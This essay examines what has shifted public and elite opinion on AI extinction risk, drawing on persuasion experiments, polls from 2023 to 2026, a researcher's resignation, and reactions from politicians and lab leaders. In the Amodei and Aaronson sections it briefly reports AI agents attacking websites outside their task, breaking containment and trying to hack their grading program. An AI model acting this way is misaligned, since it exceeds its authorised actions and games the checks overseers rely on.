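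Better motions would remove some of the confusion. *Munk Debate on AI* proposes debating instead whether to slow down research for the sake of humanity, or whether researchers should release their most advanced models openly. Tegmark had a debate of this sort in November 2025 with Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, over whether to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable (Doom Debates, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, 2025). Someone could support that ban even if they think extinction unlikely, or oppose it as unenforceable even if they think extinction likely. To learn what the audience thinks about the risk as well, an organiser could ask each person for a probability and a date before and after the debate, and publish how many people answered both times.

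## What moves public opinion: experiments and polls

The Munk vote is too weak a test to show what changes people's minds about extinction, but researchers have better methods. They can show people an argument and see whether their answers change. Pollsters can ask the public the same question every year, which reveals a trend but not its cause. They can also poll just after a dramatic event, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, though other events in the same weeks could also have affected the answers. So far the experiments have found small effects, and the polls show that many Americans were already worried before most of the famous interviews.

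### What reading an argument does

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, tested ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk on about 570 members of the American public. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Some people instead read a control text, which had the same introduction but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

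In the main round of 500 people, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Roughly 100 people (20 percent) raised their estimate, 75 (15 percent) lowered it and the other 65 percent didn't change it. If the arguments had no effect, and people who changed their answer were equally likely to go either way, a gap at least that large would still turn up about one time in fifteen.

Participants rated the control text the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero.

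AI Impacts also ranked the arguments by how much they raised people's estimates. Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or technology changing too fast, ranked highest. Arguments about dangerous new agents came next. They include the one closest to Yudkowsky's, which AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* summarises as highly competent AIs gaining power to pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. But only about 45 people read each argument, and on average nine raised their estimates and seven lowered them, so another sample could easily produce a different order.

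The appeal to expert opinion came last, which is awkward for risk advocates, who have relied on it heavily since the extinction statement of 2023. A reader of the results suggested a reason. The text gave 5 percent as an example of the risk experts see, but participants' initial estimates had a median of 11 percent and a mean of 24 percent, so many of them learned that experts were less worried than they were. If this is right, the appeal might work better with a higher number, such as Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent", or with people who start near zero.

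Counterarguments made the biggest difference. In an early round of 40 people, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When it removed the objections, the average estimate went up. The rounds were small and ran separately, so the comparison is rough. The result still matters for podcasts with a single guest, because their listeners may never hear the best objections.

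Hoes and Gilardi's much larger experiments, which had a proper control group, also found that extinction headlines raised concern only slightly.

### An hour with Nate Soares

A live event might persuade people more than a paragraph on a screen does. On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After a 13-minute talk he spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after.

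*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, groups its results by how much people said they already knew. The survey offered ranges such as 40 to 60 percent, so the average change is approximate.

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
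| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Overall, the mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People also became more confident in their answers, and newcomers' confidence rose most.

It makes sense that newcomers moved furthest, since they have the most to learn. But the study had no control group, and everyone in it had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him. They also asked about familiarity only after the event. People the talk surprised might have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

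The result for experts is based on two people out of ten. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have learned more from the objections, such as the idea that training on human text makes a model more likely to understand human values.

At Harvard, Soares could answer each objection as it came up, whereas AI Impacts' participants read the objections without replies. One commenter on the AI Impacts test proposed adding a reply to each counterargument, to see whether the effect would reverse again or settle near zero. AI Impacts hasn't reported such a test.

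Both studies measured the change straight afterwards. Researchers who contact people again after political persuasion experiments usually find that much of the effect has faded within weeks, so a rise of one point, or even six, may not last. But people get more than one message about AI, and small effects could add up if they heard the arguments often enough. Neither experiment can rule that out.

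### The same question since 2023

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare because most surveys ask a question only once. The best series on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) first asked an unusually large sample this question in April 2023 and repeated it that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from late 2024 with the same wording, and YouGov (2025) gives two later figures.

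| Date | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

The April 2023 poll came before the extinction statement, the Munk Debate and Yudkowsky's interview with Roberts, though *Time* had just published his call for a moratorium. Over the next two years the subject moved from niche podcasts to mainstream television, yet concern fell by about ten points and then regained most of that loss. Each of the 2025 polls had a margin of error of about four points, so the rise between March and June is barely large enough to be convincing. The interviews may have stopped concern from falling further, but the polls show no sign that they produced a lasting rise in those years.

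Opinion has since divided politically. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were. A message that persuaded people in general should have made conservatives more concerned too. Liberals may have heard more of the warnings or trusted them more, or they may have come to dislike AI companies for other reasons and then found the warnings easier to believe.

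Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reassure people. In the late 2024 survey, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were worried about the end of the human race, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. In another YouGov poll, 63 percent of people who often used AI tools were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. Concern about extinction in that poll extended beyond AI. About 70 percent of both users and non-users were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, and half of Americans thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years.

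General unease about AI has risen more steadily than fear of extinction. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern about AI in daily life was still growing as of June 2026, especially among young adults. In Britain, King's College London (2026) found in April 2026 that 41 percent of people were afraid of AI and only 24 percent thought it was positive for humanity. Neither the Pew nor the King's College result is about extinction.

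### How wording changes the answer

Depending on how a pollster asks, either a quarter of Americans or nearly three quarters seem to think AI might end humanity.

| What people said | Poll | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, June 2025 | 43% |
| AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
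| At least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 70% |
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |

The higher figures mostly come from questions with weaker wording. A person can agree that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival while thinking it very unlikely to do so. The polls also differ in date and sample, but a change in opinion over time can't explain the differences in their results, because the lowest figure comes from between October 2025 and September 2026, when two other pollsters found majorities.

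A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a forum post about an early YouGov poll, pointed out that asking whether people are "concerned" about extinction mixes how likely they think it is with how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly say they are very concerned. Another YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race and found 41 percent concerned. Since AI is a technology, that figure ought to be at least as high as the one for AI alone, but most of YouGov's readings for AI are higher. People seem to react to what the words bring to mind rather than add up the possibilities.

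SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes the Yahoo poll, in which YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults. More people called the destruction of humanity likely than had said they were concerned about it four months earlier. Opinion might have changed that fast, but it seems more probable that many people have no settled view and form one when they see the question.

The answer format also affects the probabilities people give. AI Impacts' participants gave lower probabilities when they clicked buttons than when they typed a number or moved a slider. Two of the buttons were for "under 1 percent" and "1 to 5 percent", which may have made small numbers seem more acceptable.

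The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, commissioned one of the polls in the table. YouGov asked 1,001 voters whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Because YouGov did the interviewing, there is no reason to doubt the count. But the statement is easy to endorse, and people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them. Even so, only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with it in a 2024 student survey. AI Impacts and Soares also have views on the subject, but their studies had less favorable results, such as the success of the music text described above.

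Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction treat AI as a leading political issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports The Argument magazine's poll of 3,008 registered voters. Six percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two, while about 2 percent thought it likely and included AI. The 6 percent includes people who worry mainly about jobs or children, so very few voters would be likely to raise extinction unprompted.

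Jain thinks this is because the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but didn't show how much this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that voters would care about AI only after a crisis. Three months later, voters' attention to AI rose sharply after a resignation letter.

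### September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Coxon posted seven paragraphs on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model first learns from enormous amounts of text. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote of the two companies. The thread had 104 million views by the next day, according to Hopkins (2026) in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*. The *Wall Street Journal* had covered it within hours, and Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly backed Coxon.

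Coxon then gave CNN the interview that Marcus disputed. By 13 September, the consumer technology site Tom's Guide had published *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, which told readers that "suddenly, everyone is talking about AI killing us". Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that the thread had 173 million views by 25 September. X counts a view whenever a post appears on somebody's screen, so fewer than 173 million people saw the thread, and many of them will have scrolled past it.

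The strongest evidence that the thread reached the public comes from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats. Johnston cites a post by its head, David Shor, reporting that AI's salience, or how much it is on people's minds, rose more in a week than in the previous year. The comparison doesn't show how large the rise was. If the share of voters who cared most about AI had grown by two points in a year, a three-point rise in a week would fit the finding. Salience also measures only attention, and people can think about a warning without believing it.

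Polls on what people think of AI show smaller changes. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, in which 39 percent said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. This was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but the margin of error was three points, so chance could account for the whole rise. Ten days later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

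YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. The poll seems to disagree with Quinnipiac's because YouGov asked how serious AI's risks were, while Quinnipiac asked about daily life. Someone who had just heard that AI might kill everyone could call the risks very serious without changing their opinion of how useful or annoying a chatbot is.

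The Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, published on 16 September, found a smaller political gap. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI would destroy humanity. The overall figure was 63 percent, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Seventeen percent of Americans were "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity, with no difference between the two groups of voters. Landymore's headline overstates the results, since people who chose "moderate" from a list did not necessarily feel terrified.

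Only 26 percent of people in Politico's poll said AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt, so most of the public had not accepted the hype objection. Trust in the companies doesn't explain this, because 74 percent in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may believe a warning from someone they distrust if it seems to go against that person's interests, and Coxon no longer worked for an AI company. Nobody has shown that leaving made him persuasive. Testing that would take an experiment that attributed the same words to different speakers.

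Polls also can't separate Coxon's effect from that of other events. Hubinger's estimate appeared in the same weeks, as did calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk for slower development, and OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of people had followed the news of AI companies' calls for slower development. The thread may have started much of this coverage, but a person who became worried in late September could have been reacting to any part of it.

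A campaign against the warnings began almost at once. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X and found a sharp increase in attacks on AI safety groups after the resignation, such as calling them a "doomer cult" or linking them to the "woke left". He traces much of this to people with ties to AI companies, their political groups and the White House. He chose the accounts because they were spreading these attacks, so his data can show when they posted but not what share of all criticism came from the industry. He writes that the campaign is working "in many ways", though his evidence for this is about politicians. The September polls show no sign of a public turn against safety rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of people wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down.

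Support for slowing AI development was broad, but support for stopping it depended on the options each poll offered. Politico found that 48 percent agreed AI was advanced enough to justify pausing its development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent chose to slow down and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Few Americans, therefore, seem to have adopted Yudkowsky's position.

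It is still unclear whether the change lasted. At the end of October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That is a high figure seven weeks after the thread, but one figure can't show whether opinion had changed since September. The best check would be for YouGov to repeat its 2023 question this winter and for Blue Rose to publish its salience figures for the months after the jump.

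### Jobs, electricity bills and data centres

Much of the hostility to AI has little to do with extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. The first group may still fear a catastrophe, but not mainly from the kind of autonomous AI that Yudkowsky describes.

Jobs are a more everyday worry than extinction. Pew's respondents had become more worried about losing jobs by June 2026, and CBS News found both concern about jobs and optimism about scientific advances. Fear for jobs and fear of extinction don't always rise together. Between August 2024 and June 2025, the share of American workers who told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48 to 31 percent, while concern about the end of the human race rose during the last few months of that period.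 So extinction polls probably measure more than a general dislike of AI, even if that dislike affects the answers.

People have been able to vote on AI near their homes through ballot measures on data centres. By CNBC's count, 41 measures to restrict them were on local ballots in ten states on 3 November 2026, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The votes came eight weeks after Coxon's thread, and some people may have wanted to slow down superintelligence by blocking data centres. But residents who had never heard of Coxon also had reason to oppose a noisy building that might raise the price of electricity, and the ballots didn't record why people voted as they did.

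## What has moved politicians, laboratory leaders and commentators

Voters can block a data centre, but a few officials and company heads have far more say over how fast the most advanced AI develops. A podcast or article that changed the mind of one of them could matter more than a shift of several points in the polls.

The best evidence of what changed someone's mind about AI risk is their own account, although people often misjudge what persuaded them and may prefer to credit facts rather than a persuasive speaker. Dated essays, acknowledgements and other documents can confirm or correct that account. Often the only evidence is that a leader spoke about AI soon after a famous interview, and somebody assumes the interview was the cause.

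### Laughter at the White House

On 30 March 2023, a day after *Time* published Yudkowsky's call for a moratorium, the Fox News reporter Peter Doocy raised it at the White House press briefing. He quoted Yudkowsky's warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The reporters laughed. Jean-Pierre said several times that the government had a "comprehensive process", and pointed to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published five months earlier.

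Five days later President Biden met his science advisers to discuss AI, but the agenda suggests that Yudkowsky's article was not the reason. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Biden planned to discuss rights, safety and national security, and to repeat his call for a privacy law to protect children. He had been asking for that law since before the article appeared.

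There is better evidence that a film affected Biden. Bruce Reed, then his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI before he signed his executive order on AI that October. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed worked with Biden on the order, but his remark implies that Biden was probably already worried before he saw the film.

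Yudkowsky got politicians' attention. He told TIME that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void" when he went on Bankless, and that he gave more interviews because people listened. One was on a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman from Texas. The hour-long interview shows that Crenshaw was curious, but not that he came to agree with Yudkowsky.

### Vance and "AI 2027"

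J. D. Vance is the most senior politician known to have read a popular account of AI catastrophe. In May 2025 the vice president told the *New York Times* podcaster Ross Douthat that he was worried about AI and had read "AI 2027", the paper by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Douthat's recent guests.

Vance has said that he read AI 2027, but his comments don't show that it changed his policy. When Douthat asked him about pausing AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." The blogger SE Gyges quotes this answer in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* and concludes that the scenario failed completely if its purpose was to make officials take a pause seriously. A reader found that uncharitable, arguing that Washington had treated every new technology as a contest with China for a decade, so getting a vice president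 to discuss a pause at all was a great success for one piece of writing.

The reader has a point about attention, but Vance's later record supports Gyges on policy. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Vance called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". This resembles Marc Andreessen's argument about bootleggers, so if either side's popular arguments had influenced Vance's policy by then, they were the sceptics'.

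Vance has also publicly raised worries about AI that don't depend on any risk of extinction. Earlier that month he told a Christian podcaster that he sensed "spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, mentioned a burial ceremony for a retired AI model, and called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic" (Lotz, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). At the end of the month he complained of "doomerism" and dismissed the idea of an AI that seizes nuclear weapons, but warned that the most advanced models already posed serious cybersecurity risks (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*). On 1 December he said AI might produce extreme inequality and turn Americans into wage slaves, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026, *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"*).

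The dates that made "AI 2027" memorable later became a liability. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan reacted angrily when one of the scenario's creators moved the forecast back. Kokotajlo's group had always allowed for a later date, but an official who remembers only the title will feel misled. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described the group's newer proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries.

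### Patel, Aaronson and the front page

Dwarkesh Patel, who has interviewed nearly everyone in this debate, changed his mind in November 2026 about how soon superintelligence will arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would have put it "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects it by 2030, and thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even months. Because he has interviewed so many of the people involved, his change of mind is a good test of whether the interviews had any effect.

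Patel calls AI's progress in mathematics "a really important update". In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from high-school competitions. By autumn 2026 an OpenAI system had solved, in 88 hours, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that AI can prove theorems but shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel accepts this, but thinks it matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly value a solved problem for the concepts it leads to, whereas an AI company wants a recipe that trains a better model, even if nobody understands why it works. AI may be able to find such a recipe through enormous persistence and a talent for combining known ideas. Patel also cites the evaluation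 group METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and found that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI.

Patel's most famous interviews had not persuaded him. He interviewed Yudkowsky for four hours in 2023, and Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander about "AI 2027" in 2025. Yet he says he spent much of the next year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities, his main reason for expecting slower progress.

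Conversation also contributed. Patel says that during the three months in which his views changed, he was debating the question "both on and off the podcast". He also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", for working with him on significant parts of the essay. The mathematical results did not include a forecast for AI research, and Larsen, a risk advocate, helped him work one out. Patel changed his forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, but someone could accept the new date and still expect superintelligence to be harmless.

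Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who once discussed AI with Yudkowsky and Marcus on a podcast, describes a similar change of mind. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said they would start to panic when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved Millennium problems. Since all of this has now happened, he thinks an honest sceptic of 2006 should be panicking. He grants that Yudkowsky has the air of a messianic prophet, but says Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes and that "you and I were wrong". He writes that people no longer have to believe in arguments and extrapolations, "but only in the front-page news".

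Aaronson's story suggests the arguments mattered more than that. He knew which headlines to look for because people had been arguing about such events for twenty years. Korman, who hadn't adopted that outlook, saw a similar break-in as an ordinary security failure. An argument may therefore fail to persuade someone for years and then determine how they interpret the news. A survey taken right after a talk or an interview would miss that effect.

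### Amodei, Altman and Musk

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked the whole industry to slow down. In an introduction to a French translation published the same day, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Puel (2026) asked whether Amodei had changed his doctrine.

Amodei says his views had shifted over the previous few months because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. By his account, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He thinks more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have done catastrophic damage, and says milder incidents have happened at other companies, including his own.

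Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's essay appeared. His thread may have affected when Amodei published or how urgently he wrote, but the idea was older. Johnston notes that more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had endorsed pacing in July. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He had also been discussing the danger with Yudkowsky since 2013. If risk advocates shaped his views, they probably did so in those early conversations rather than through podcasts in 2023.

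His plan has three steps:

1. Companies let outside evaluators work among their staff, check that they keep their safety promises and report incidents.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

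Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In October it gave six METR staff employee-like access, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This is a real change in the company's behaviour, but evaluators who watch and report don't by themselves slow anything down. The steps that would slow things down depend on rivals and governments.

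Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is surely true, and it also gives a company that considers itself careful a reason to keep building.

Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay. At the end of November, Altman and Greg Brockman went further and proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

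Altman and Musk had both worried about AI for some time. In 2014 Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". This is good evidence that the book, which was written for general readers, at least strengthened his fears. But those fears didn't keep him from building AI. In March 2023 he registered his own AI company, xAI, and later that month signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. His support for slowing AI development is therefore a poor guide to what he will do.

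Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky, a risk advocate, had "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, who was horrified by what OpenAI was doing. But his account is first-hand, and it suggests that people can accept the argument that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and then decide to build it.

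### Trump's autumn

President Trump's public position shifted several times within three months:

- **14 September:** He calls fears about AI a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", as Global News reports in *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*.
- **29 September:** He and AI companies sign a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter discusses in *What's In A Name?* (2026).
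- **4 October:** He announces a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as the Washington Examiner reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).
- **Early November:** He says "I don't mind guardrails", provided they don't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).
- **19 November:** He tells foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reports in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

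By early December the task force had set deadlines, and six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax, but someone who finds that fear absurd may still want guardrails against hackers, which is roughly Vance's position. Trump's later remarks don't show that he came to believe in extinction risk.

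Trump hasn't credited any argument, book or interview with the change in tone. Vance came closest to explaining it when he said, after a White House meeting with technology leaders, that Trump wanted to respond to Americans' concerns without letting fear drive policy. If that is right, the popular debate reached Trump through voters, who were about to choose a new Congress, and he could respond to their fears without sharing them. But Vance had good reason to describe the president as responsive. The companies were also making their own case in private, and the timing is just as consistent with their having influenced him.

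### The campaign against risk advocates

Johnston studied the attacks on risk advocates after Coxon's resignation. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect over 10,000 posts, then sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts described effective altruism, the charity movement that has funded much AI safety work, as a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left", criticised METR or claimed that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Versions of all nine had been around long before the resignation. Johnston thinks the attacks on METR were a reaction to Amodei's essay, which named the group as a possible evaluator.

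He largely blames an overlapping network that includes the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and the White House. The White House shared a Pentagon account's post demanding "Americanism, not effective altruism". But some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few were left-wing writers who dismiss the fears as hype.

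The ties are the strongest part of Johnston's analysis, because anyone can check who funds or works for a political group. His evidence of coordination is weaker, because a resignation that dominated the news would have made critics respond at the same time even if none of them had spoken to each other. He also searched only for one side's messages, so his data can't show whether risk advocates posted in equally organised bursts.

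Johnston has a stake in the subject because he is one of the people under attack. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies over safety, and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the group for information about its funding. He concedes that many well-funded groups promote concern about AI risk and that they deserve scrutiny too.

AI companies have funded both sides of the election fight over AI laws. Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who has himself proposed limits on AI. Meta put tens of millions more into its own political committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

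Critics are right that risk advocacy has rich backers, and its advocates look much richer if philanthropy counts. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the open letter calling for a pause. His gift was worth more than five times what Leading the Future said it raised in 2025. Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had spent around $300 million on AI safety by 2023. Politico reported that year that Open Philanthropy was also paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices.

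The two sums fund different work, since most of Open Philanthropy's AI grants paid for research and training, while a political committee exists to win elections. But a researcher on a grant may also go on podcasts or advise a senator, so nobody can cleanly separate the money spent on studying the risk from the money spent on persuading people of it. It is also impossible to tell from either total whether the money changed a politician's position.

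### Economists

Alex Tabarrok, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tyler Cowen, reprinted a long extract from Aaronson's post without comment in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026). This put Aaronson's panic in front of many economists, but it is weak evidence that Tabarrok shares it and even weaker evidence that his profession does.

Economists study very powerful AI more than they did in 2023. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American network of academic economists, held a workshop on the economics of transformative AI in September 2025, and Anton Korinek leads a research initiative on the same subject at the University of Virginia. In a June 2026 episode of Patel's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed what would remain scarce after human-level AI, how to tax and share the new wealth, and whether inequality must rise sharply.

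Most of these questions assume that people survive. Charles Jones and Jakub Growiec have published models that include extinction, but Growiec's trouble with journals suggests that editors are still wary of the subject. There seems to be no survey of economists that used the same question about extinction before and after 2023, so nobody can say whether the profession as a whole has become more worried.
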